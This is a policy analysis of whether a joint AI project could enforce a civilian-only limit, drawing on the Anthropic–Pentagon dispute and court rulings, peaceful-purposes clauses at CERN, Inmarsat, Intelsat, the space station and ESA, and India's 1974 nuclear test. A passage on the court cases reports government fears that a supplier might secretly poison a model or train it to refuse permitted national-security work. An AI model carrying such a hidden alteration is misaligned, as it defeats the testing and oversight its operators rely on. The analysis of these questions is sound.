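Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a deployed model. It therefore had little more control over Claude on military systems than if it had handed over the weights, and much less than it would have had under ordinary hosted access. The court called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If a unit had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would have had no technical means of detecting or stopping it.

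A joint project that placed copies of its model in members' secure data centres could easily end up in the same position. Before delivery, it would need to negotiate for logs and a way to shut the model down, and a defence ministry would probably refuse both.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", which had been part of its Pentagon policy from the beginning.

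Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law had not anticipated this. The company also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei objected to using Claude for autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so grave. This left open the possibility that a better model would be suitable.

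The surveillance argument conflicts directly with the "any lawful use" standard, because a contract that permits everything lawful has the same gaps as the law. The argument about autonomous weapons challenges the standard less in principle, since an army doesn't want weapons that don't work either. But the Pentagon wanted to judge for itself when the technology was ready.

Both of Anthropic's limits applied to particular tasks, so any military user could still use Claude. They allowed nearly everything that a civilian-only limit would forbid, from keeping personnel records to attacking an enemy's computers. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, so it would not have covered a foreign member of a joint project.

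### Why the Pentagon objected

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He said it also did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide how the military could use the models.

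The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would be a serious problem for a commander in the middle of an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

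Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. The court papers don't show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it. Because the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, asking people was one of the few ways to find out. A joint project that relied on such questions to check on its members could expect similar complaints from their defence ministries.

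In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he is concerned about the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. This is a good reason for a defence ministry to choose another supplier, but a much weaker one for calling Anthropic a potential saboteur, as the Pentagon then did.

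### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential for national defence. Invoking the Act would imply that Claude was essential, which is hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

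Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

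The dispute soon affected civilian agencies that had no part in the argument over weapons. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. A government that disagreed with a joint project over military use could likewise stop its hospitals and ministries from using the shared models, or withdraw its funding.

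The Pentagon also found another supplier within hours of the break with Anthropic, when OpenAI announced an agreement with it. In a staff memo published by The Information, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost a customer, and his memo is not evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

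The two sides kept negotiating after the designation. On 4 March, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had signed a memorandum describing Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made two designations under separate laws. Anthropic challenged one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). The California case also covered the orders by Trump and Hegseth.

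| Date in 2026 | Court | Law behind the designation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Suspended the designation and both orders |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain law | Refused to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | California | Section 3252 | Found the designation and the ban on Claude unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

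In the August decision, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had failed to give the company notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with the company.

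The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and the government did not rebut it. Government lawyers then warned that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and controls when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its claim of danger rested only on its distrust of Anthropic.

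The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the Pentagon. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), says the exclusion followed Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. The majority thus attributed the dispute to contract terms rather than Anthropic's speech, a point Reason made in its headline, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

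Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon feared that Claude would then refuse national security work that the department considered necessary and permitted by its contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

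The two decisions can both stand because they concern different laws, but the judges assessed the same fear of sabotage very differently. Lin's reasoning on this is more convincing. The Pentagon had trusted Anthropic for two years under the same restrictions, found no sign of tampering and kept negotiating after it had declared the company a threat. The majority's decision depends more on how far judges should defer to a defence secretary. Tests can miss behaviour that someone has hidden in a model, but this is true of every supplier's models, and the Pentagon continued to buy from others.

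The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes it harder for joint projects to justify building a civilian-only limit into a model's weights, for example by training it to refuse military work. The majority accepted the fear of something similar as grounds for excluding a supplier. A joint project would announce the restriction in advance, so it could not fairly be accused of sabotage. But a government might still decide that its civilian ministries shouldn't depend on a model that foreigners had trained to refuse some of its requests.

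### Where the case stands

Huamani reported that the September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar it from Defense Department work. The Pentagon was already treating Anthropic as excluded before that ruling. On 3 September, a week after Lin's decision, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

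Lin's decision still applies beyond the Pentagon's own purchasing, because it rejected both the government-wide ban on Anthropic and the order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the September decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026) criticised the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive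 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

The full court is unlikely to make the Pentagon use Claude, and Anthropic has not asked it to. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth had a legal duty to seek less intrusive measures, and that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Lin likewise wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor.

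### What the supplier could withhold

Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract or supply the next model, but it could not take back the models already on military systems. It didn't try to, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company providing ordinary hosted access could also have cut off the service.

Even that power depends on the government of the country where the company operates. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the transition, and Hegseth announced that the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. The threat to use the Defense Production Act went further. A joint project with all its computers in one member state would be exposed to similar pressure from that state. The project would be safer if several members had to agree before anyone could release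 the weights or change the terms of access, and if no single government could seize a working copy.

Refusing to supply one model also doesn't prevent a state from getting the capability elsewhere. The Pentagon already had Google's models on GenAI.mil and turned to OpenAI within hours. The court papers don't show that it has used another company's model for either of the purposes Anthropic refused. But Anthropic's refusal would prevent such use only if every other capable supplier also refused and no open-weight model was good enough.

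A supplier has more influence when its model is clearly better than the alternatives. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and offered government partners access. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying the model at about the same time. The D.C. Circuit had just left the second designation in force, but the government was apparently willing to work with a supplier it had called a threat when it wanted that supplier's best model. There is no sign that Anthropic used Mythos to win back its two restrictions.

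A civilian-only limit would restrict a government much more than the two narrow exceptions Anthropic asked for. It would bar all 1.5 million users of GenAI.mil from the shared model, including those who only write reports. The Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic's exceptions suggests that a powerful member would resist such a limit if it had no other source of good models.

A civilian-only limit would avoid some of the problems that made Anthropic's terms hard to sustain. Anthropic's two bans applied to particular tasks inside a customer that already used Claude for many others, including the analysis of targets in Iran. Nobody outside the Pentagon could tell when a permitted task became a forbidden one, and the Pentagon came to see the restrictions as a threat to operations that depended on the model. If a joint project never supplied a defence ministry, the ministry would not build its operations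 around the model. Any copy found on a military network would be a breach, regardless of how it was used. Governments would also have accepted the limit when they joined, whereas the Pentagon was trying to remove restrictions written by a company.

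## Peaceful-purposes clauses at CERN, Inmarsat, the space station and ESA

Governments have several times accepted a limit on military involvement as a condition of joining a shared technical organisation. The 1953 treaty founding the physics laboratory CERN includes one. The satellite operators Inmarsat and Intelsat, the International Space Station and the European Space Agency (ESA) each adopted one later. Armed forces have benefited from the work of all five, and this was mostly within the rules as the members interpreted them.

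### Two readings of "peaceful"

The CERN and Intelsat treaties mention military work. Those for Inmarsat, the space station and ESA use the word "peaceful", which diplomats had already argued about in debates on outer space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 uses the word several times without defining it.

Lawyers disagree about whether "peaceful" means non-military, which would bar an army from taking part at all, or non-aggressive, which would allow it to do anything short of unlawful attack. The United States adopted the non-aggressive reading early on. The Soviet Union publicly argued for the non-military reading while flying its own military satellites. Most states now follow the non-aggressive reading, at least for space.

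Its supporters can point to the rest of the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. In orbit, it forbids only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The drafters would hardly have needed to list these bans if they thought that "peaceful" already ruled out military activity.

Opponents cite the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits military measures. They think "peaceful" should mean the same thing in both treaties. They also argue that nobody would let a country build nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the grounds that it had no aggressive plans for them. This is a good argument about nuclear law, but it didn't change what states did in space, where both superpowers depended on military satellites.

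If "peaceful" means only "non-aggressive", a peaceful-purposes clause adds very little, because the United Nations Charter already forbids aggression. A defence ministry could use a shared AI model to plan logistics, sift intercepted messages and direct air defences, and describe all this as non-aggressive. A joint project that wanted to exclude military use would therefore need to write "non-military" or "civilian" into its treaty.

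### CERN's limit on its own work

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) provides that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires it to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available. The Convention does not use the word "peaceful".

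The French text is a little clearer, with a phrase meaning that the organisation refrains from any activity for military purposes. In both languages the duty falls on CERN itself. The article doesn't forbid member states to do military research or to use what they learn from CERN in that research.

Once CERN publishes a result in a journal, a weapons laboratory can read it as easily as a university can. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, which put the software in the public domain in 1993. Armed forces use the Web every day, and this does not put CERN in breach of its convention.

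The convention also gives CERN no way to investigate its members, including what their defence ministries do with accelerator research. Article III calls for members to help exchange scientific information, but allows each one to withhold anything whose disclosure it considers contrary to its security.

CERN's general principles for AI now set the same rule, allowing only non-military uses of AI at the organisation. The rule covers people's use of AI in their work at CERN, but the AI methods that CERN researchers publish are open to everyone, like their other results.

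The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, Russia, declares that its research results "can be used only for peaceful purposes", according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). This is much closer to a civilian-only limit than CERN's wording, but it is hard to see how JINR could enforce this limit against a stranger who reads its papers.

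In a joint AI project, CERN's ban on military work would conflict with its requirement to publish results. A project that published as CERN does would release its model's weights, and any army could then download them. The project could keep its own staff out of military work and still be one of the world's largest suppliers of military AI.

### How CERN applies the rule

John Ellis, a theoretical physicist who spent most of his career at CERN, writes in his contribution to the paper by Altmann and colleagues that, to his knowledge, CERN has always applied the clause strictly, mainly by refusing partners.

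Ellis once accompanied a director-general to a research group that hoped to work with CERN. The talk went well until the hosts mentioned, while Ellis was out of the room, that they worked on military laser systems. The meeting ended soon afterwards. When another institute approached CERN, CERN checked the institute's background, found that it worked on ballistic missiles and dropped the idea. Ellis names neither the institutes nor the countries, so nobody else can check the stories, but they show CERN turning away partners it would otherwise have wanted.

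CERN works with the civilian groups at some institutes that also do military research, provided that a fence across the campus separates them from the military groups. Unlike most ways of separating civilian from military work, a fence is visible. It controls who takes part in an experiment but not who reads the results, which it doesn't need to control because the physics is published.

About 12,000 external researchers from over 100 countries carry out most of the science at CERN. Those from non-member states come under cooperation agreements, which specify that the partners will use the results of the cooperation only for non-military purposes. The agreements for individual experiments have similar wording. Article II does not require members to make this commitment about later use.

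Ellis concedes that it is hard to monitor whether every visiting scientist lives up to CERN's peaceful mission, though CERN expects them to follow its code of conduct. In effect, CERN checks institutions before they join and trusts them afterwards. That is probably good enough for research into the Higgs boson, which has little immediate military use. A defence ministry would have a much stronger reason to break a peaceful-use commitment if the shared result were a leading AI model.

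### Warships on Inmarsat

Inmarsat sold a service that armed forces wanted from the start. It began in 1979 as an intergovernmental organisation that provided satellite links to ships, above all for distress and safety calls, and later extended them to aircraft and vehicles. Article 3 of its convention, as published by the United Nations, reads: "The Organization shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes."

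By 1995 Inmarsat had 79 member states and had commissioned more than 50,000 mobile terminals. *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (Auckenthaler, 1995), written by the organisation's general counsel, describes equipment ranging from a ship's dish about a metre across to a set that fitted in a briefcase. Such equipment could be as useful to a navy as to a shipping company, and the US Navy used Inmarsat for communications in support of the 1991 Gulf War.

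A description quoted in IT Law Wiki's *International Maritime Satellite Corporation* recommends Inmarsat for normal operations and for periods of "contingency or crisis", but warns that it lacks the jamming resistance that tactical use requires. *The Future Use of DSCS and Commercial Satellites in the U.S. Navy*, a thesis by Zoppa, an American officer, recommends Inmarsat and Intelsat as extra capacity for surges in demand. Demand for military communications surges most in a war, which is when a peaceful-purposes clause ought to matter.

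Lawyers disagreed about whether the Navy's use in the Gulf was a breach. They held roughly three positions:

- Inmarsat's own lawyers took "peaceful" to mean unrelated to armed conflict. A ship involved in a conflict could use the system only for distress and safety calls and other humanitarian purposes.
- COMSAT, the American company that represented the United States in Inmarsat, thought that armed forces could install terminals and use them freely in peacetime. During hostilities they could also use them in support of United Nations resolutions or for humanitarian purposes.
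- Some experts thought the clause added nothing to the limits that international law places on any satellite operator.

None of the three readings would have barred armed forces from the system entirely. Even under Inmarsat's old reading, the strictest, permission depended on whether there was a conflict, not on who was calling, so a warship on a routine voyage could telephone home. Under that reading, the Gulf War traffic was a breach unless it concerned safety or humanitarian work. Under COMSAT's, it was lawful because the Security Council had authorised the use of force against Iraq.

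COMSAT had a financial interest in reading the peaceful-purposes clause generously, because companies like it financed Inmarsat and sold its services. These companies also held votes on Inmarsat's governing council in proportion to their investment, which depended on how much they used the system. Heavy naval use through COMSAT would therefore, if anything, have increased COMSAT's votes.

Inmarsat was arguably "acting" when it relayed a warship's call, even though a postal service doesn't go to war by delivering a general's letters. Carrying messages was Inmarsat's only business, so the clause would have applied to almost nothing if that didn't count as acting. Inmarsat's lawyers evidently thought it did, since they wrote a policy for ships in conflict.

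### What Inmarsat could see and what it did

Inmarsat was better placed to enforce its rule than most AI model suppliers in the earlier cases. It kept the satellites, which every terminal needed to work, as a company offering hosted access keeps the weights. An amended text of its convention (United Nations, 1990) tasked it with setting criteria for approving terminals and for monitoring their performance.

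Inmarsat could therefore know which terminals were on its network, and presumably which of them were on warships. But to enforce its policy, it needed to know what a warship's calls were about. During a conflict, a captain was allowed to report a fire on board but not to ask for ammunition, and Inmarsat could not tell the two calls apart without listening in. Even that would not have helped if the navy encrypted its traffic. A ban on all warships would have been far easier to enforce, because Inmarsat could have applied it when it approved the terminal.

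Governments also helped supervise Inmarsat. They licensed stations on their own territory and met in an assembly that reviewed whether Inmarsat's activities were consistent with the convention. But the assembly could only express views and make recommendations on such matters, and the US government was the one best placed to stop the US Navy from using its terminals.

Inmarsat tolerated the use and later changed its reading of the clause. Auckenthaler reports that under the new reading, forces acting under the auspices of the Security Council could use the system even while fighting, if the fighting was part of their mission. Whether this covers much of what the coalition navies did in 1991 depends on the meaning of "auspices", since they had the council's authorisation but served under American command.

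Inmarsat had good reason to reinterpret its peaceful-purposes clause instead of amending it. A new interpretation took effect at once, while an amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the member states, representing two-thirds of the investment. The amendment on aircraft took four years to get through, and the one on land vehicles had been pending for more than six years when Auckenthaler wrote.

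Auckenthaler defends this way of reading a treaty in a different context, the creation of an affiliated company that the convention did not provide for. He argues that a treaty founding an organisation is like a constitution, and that the founders' early intentions should not override the political will of the current members. This makes sense for an organisation that has to keep up with new technology, but it also means that a state that joins because of a clause can't count on the clause keeping its meaning.

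Governments turned Inmarsat into a private company in 1999. The small intergovernmental body that remained, now called IMSO, oversees satellite distress services for ships, and the convention published by IMSO (2024) still obliges it to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes". The clause no longer binds the business that runs the satellites. Inmarsat Government, the part of that business that sells to the US government, advertises terminals for airborne surveillance and reconnaissance, as well as $578 million of work for the US Navy.

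### Intelsat's narrower exclusion

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, barred military use in only one of its two classes of service. Its 1973 agreement allowed it to provide specialised services, such as radio navigation, weather observation and space research, on request but "other than for military purposes". The agreement put no such condition on public telecommunications services, which included telephone, telegraph and television links, so a defence ministry could lease telephone circuits like any other customer.

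This rule was modest, and Intelsat could apply it. A customer who wanted a specialised service had to ask for it and agree terms, so Intelsat learned of the purpose before it supplied anything. It didn't have to judge what people said on the telephone. The nearest equivalent for an AI project would be to let everyone use the standard model but refuse to fine-tune a version for an army. The army could still use the standard model for whatever it was capable of.

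Intelsat never opposed military users as such, and it promised free satellite capacity to United Nations peacekeeping forces in some situations.

The exclusion was also only a small burden on the most powerful members. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project, notes that militaries set up separate satellite systems. The United States held 60.1% of the votes under the 1964 interim agreements, so the other members could hardly have made it accept a rule that left its forces without satellites. If its armed forces had depended on Intelsat, it would probably have wanted different wording.

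Besides circuits, Intelsat's members got free access to its inventions and technical data under the interim agreements. The later agreement's exclusion of military services applied to what Intelsat supplied from orbit, so it did not prevent an engineer from using the same knowledge in a military satellite.

### Each partner judges for itself on the space station

The agreement governing the International Space Station describes it as a civil station for peaceful purposes. Under the agreement, the partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. The United States decides for the American laboratory, the European partners for theirs and Japan for its own.

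This arrangement came out of a dispute over military research. President Reagan invited American allies to join the project in 1984, and they planned for a civilian station. Late in 1986 the Pentagon said it wanted to keep the option of military research on board. The allies objected, and the talks became difficult. The 1988 agreement let each side apply its own understanding of "peaceful" to its own equipment. In an accompanying letter, the United States recorded its view that it could use its part of the station for national security purposes. When Russia joined, the partners negotiated a new agreement, signed in 1998, that kept the same arrangement.

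A partner may not invoke its right to judge which uses are peaceful to deny another partner its share of the station's electricity and other common resources. Europe, for example, can refuse a military experiment in its own laboratory, but it can't cut off the power to one in another partner's laboratory.

The power to refuse a use still has some value. NASA has the right to use almost half of the research space in the European and Japanese laboratories, in return for services such as transport and power. If it wanted to put a military experiment there, the European partners or Japan would decide whether the experiment was peaceful. Japan would once have judged this fairly strictly, because its parliament resolved in 1969 to limit space activity to peaceful purposes, and the government long took "peaceful" to mean non-military. A 2008 law moved Japan towards reading it as non-aggressive.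 The station agreement didn't have to change, because it had never specified which reading applied.

The US Defense Department has since sent experiments to the station through its Space Test Program, so letting each partner judge its own use does permit military research in practice. A partner that approves its own use can scarcely breach such a rule, so nobody needs to detect breaches. Petras's *The Convergence of U.S. Military and Commercial Space Activities* discusses the station's "peaceful use" as part of a case for legal reform.

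A joint AI project could adopt the arrangement by giving each member a copy of the model and letting each member decide what counts as peaceful. Governments would find such an agreement easy to sign, but it would not help a member that had joined in the hope of slowing military competition, because its rivals would judge their own compliance.

### How ESA moved towards defence

ESA's convention of 1975 commits the agency to promote European cooperation in space for "exclusively peaceful purposes". One of ESA's two predecessors, the European launcher organisation ELDO, was already under a similar limit. Its convention states that the organisation "shall concern itself only with peaceful applications" of its rockets (FCDO copy, 1964). The first stage of ELDO's rocket was Blue Streak, which Britain had designed as a nuclear missile and then abandoned as a weapon. The clause covered the rocket's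 future use but not its origin.

For its first decades ESA had little to do with defence ministries, and many people took its peaceful-purposes clause to mean non-military. Caution made sense because several of its members were neutral states. The agency's programmes then began to attract military users. ESA helped the European Union develop Galileo, a satellite navigation system under civilian control. Besides its open signal, Galileo has an encrypted one reserved mainly for public authorities, including those responsible for national security.

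In the early 2000s ESA's management concluded that the agency's convention did not prevent it from working on security and defence programmes. This interpretation took "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive", and it brought ESA's practice into line with how most of its members already read space law. In 2011 ESA signed a cooperation arrangement with the European Defence Agency, which helps European Union members develop military capabilities together.

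Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led ESA to expand this work. In November 2025, ministers from ESA's member states met in Bremen and committed a record €22.1 billion to the agency. They also backed European Resilience from Space, an initiative to combine observation, communications and navigation for users that include defence ministries, though the convention kept the words "exclusively peaceful purposes". Europe wanted to depend less on American satellites.

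No outside body is responsible for deciding whether ESA's members have misread their own treaty. A strict reader might say that ESA has broken its promise, but the states that made the promise also voted for the new work. ESA's members choose which optional programmes to fund, so a neutral country that disliked the change could decline to pay for it. This gave neutral countries some protection, though they couldn't stop the others from going ahead.

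### Why the clauses lasted

| Organisation | What the text limits | Who decides what complies | What armed forces could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | The laboratory's own work | CERN and its council | Use everything it publishes |
| Inmarsat | The organisation's actions | The organisation and its members | Use terminals in peacetime, and later in UN-backed combat |
| Intelsat | Specialised services | Intelsat, when a customer applied | Lease ordinary circuits |
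| Space station | Use of the station | The partner that provides the module | Run experiments that their own government approved |
| ESA | The agency's purposes | The member states | Use systems that ESA develops |

None of these organisations forced a major military power to give up something it badly wanted. The CERN and Intelsat clauses were too narrow to restrict their members' armed forces. On the space station, each partner judged its own conduct. The Inmarsat and ESA clauses were broader, but their interpretation loosened as the members' military needs grew.

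This is not an accident of drafting, because a state can usually leave an organisation, cut its funding or build its own system. A clause that hurt an important member would therefore have been unlikely to keep its original meaning. The Pentagon's behaviour towards the space station, and more recently towards Anthropic, suggests how such a member responds when a limit might affect it.

The legal form of a civilian-only rule also affects how easily it can be dropped. CERN's convention can change only if every member state accepts the amendment in writing, so a single government could block the removal of its peaceful-purposes clause. Many other research institutes have similar commitments with weaker legal protection. Altmann and colleagues count more than 70 German universities and research institutions with "civil clauses", under which they limit themselves to civilian work. In 2024 the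 state of Bavaria passed a law that pushes its universities to cooperate with the army and prohibits such clauses. DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, excludes military research under a guiding principle of its own, not a treaty. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion about whether to keep that exclusion. Staff and others protested, and a petition followed.

CERN's founders also chose wording that is harder to reinterpret. People can argue about whether air defence is peaceful, but it is plainly a military requirement. Of the five clauses, CERN's has changed least in meaning, probably partly because of its wording and partly because no defence ministry has been pressing to have its weapons designed there.

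### The argument that CERN's clause succeeded

Ellis thinks CERN's clause was there to let scientists from countries hostile to each other work together, and it did. CERN has hosted research teams from India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, Iran and the United States, and until recently Russia and Ukraine. He believes CERN's insistence on avoiding any link with military research played a key part in making it a global centre. He would therefore object to judging the clause by whether it kept physics away from armies.

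The mechanism is plausible because a government that sends physicists to Geneva can be fairly sure that they are not helping a rival build weapons, and the rival can be equally sure about its own physicists. The publication rule reinforces this, since no partner gets secret results. On this account, CERN needs to control only the work done on its own site, which it can do, and does not need to track how governments use the results.

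Other explanations fit the same facts. CERN has machines that no country could easily afford alone, and physicists will tolerate a lot to use them. Its research also has little direct military value, so rivals would have had little to fear from one another even without the clause. Ellis and his co-authors are campaigning for civil clauses, and they do not compare CERN with a similar laboratory that lacked one. Still, some of CERN's partners would surely have stayed away if it had done weapons work, and its refusal of the laser group and the missile institute made the commitment believable.

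This is a reason for a joint AI project to ban itself from military work, even if the same ban on its members proves impossible to enforce. Rivals may be willing to join a laboratory only if it designs no weapons. The ban would reassure them less than it does at CERN, because a rival there gains a physics paper, while a rival in an AI project might gain a model that its army could start using the same week.

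Wide membership also depends on more than the clause. CERN kept working with Soviet scientists through the Cold War, but after the invasion of Ukraine its council decided not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes, which ran out in 2024. The council acted because of the war and did not have to show that anyone had misused CERN's results. CERN continued to cooperate with JINR under restrictive conditions. Altmann and colleagues oppose the decision to let the agreements lapse and fear that some of the excluded scientists will now turn to military research. The Russian institutes lost their place in the experiments but can still read everything that CERN publishes.

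## India's 1974 nuclear test and what verified peaceful use requires

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosive under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use only. Unlike the members of Inmarsat and ESA, who loosened their peaceful-purposes clauses by agreement, India acted on its own reading of its promise, and its suppliers objected. No outside inspectors tracked the plutonium. Governments have since built an inspection system for nuclear material, which researchers now study as a possible model for AI agreements.

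### What India promised

Reactors make plutonium as a by-product when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant can separate it from the used fuel, and the separated plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or into a bomb.

In April 1956, Canada agreed to provide the reactor as development aid. According to Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid for design and manufacture and trained the staff, while India supplied the site and local labour. Abraham and Ramana, two scholars of India's nuclear programme, quote the central clause, which plainly covered plutonium because it required India to ensure that "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" served peaceful purposes only.

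The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water, which slows neutrons and so keeps this type of reactor running. A State Department cable (1970) quotes the contract, which limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The quoted wording doesn't mention plutonium, so the United States had a somewhat weaker claim than Canada to control what the reactor produced.

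The checks were even weaker. The State Department's *Safeguards* (1960) records what Canadian diplomat Harry Williamson disclosed about a confidential letter from Canada to Prime Minister Nehru. India would keep its own records and audit its own fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two governments would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although Canada conceded in the letter that nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor. The American official who read the letter told Williamson it meant Canada had no safeguards.

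Williamson privately agreed that the terms were poor. He explained that the 1956 agreement had not provided for inspection and that by 1960 Canada was too deeply involved to insist on it. If Canada had walked away, India might have finished the reactor with its own fuel, and a failure would have embarrassed Canada. A joint AI project would face the same problem if it promised the model before settling inspection terms.

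### The argument over a peaceful explosion

Indian officials maintained that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful if it dug a canal or a reservoir. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri had told parliament in 1964 that nuclear devices might be used to build "big tunnels". American and Soviet weapons laboratories had already promoted such explosions, and *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*, a briefing by Sisco (1972), discusses a proposal that the United States offer India "peaceful nuclear explosion services". India had not joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons give up nuclear explosives of every kind.

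The United States replied that the technology was the same whatever the purpose, because any device that can move a mountain can destroy a city. In November 1970, American officials told India's Atomic Energy Commission in writing that using CIRUS plutonium in any explosive would break the heavy water contract. India did not accept this, so both sides knew they disagreed more than three years before the test.

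Schneider (1974) reported in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable sent on the day of the test, that the Indians "of course, do not agree with our interpretation". He also reviewed India's public statements to see whether its government had lied, and wrote that "we find no dissimulation here".

The suppliers had the better technical argument, since India now admits that it tested a weapon design (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). But the suppliers had accepted a promise of peaceful use that didn't define "peaceful", and they left the reactor running after they learned that India defined the word differently.

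Canada and the United States also had little idea of what was happening to the plutonium. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes a "blackout" of Indian production figures from about 1970, which prompted Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, to warn India directly. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. American intelligence put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even", and the explosion surprised Washington. Three months later, officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission still wanted to clarify whether American heavy water had helped to make the plutonium, according to the commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974).

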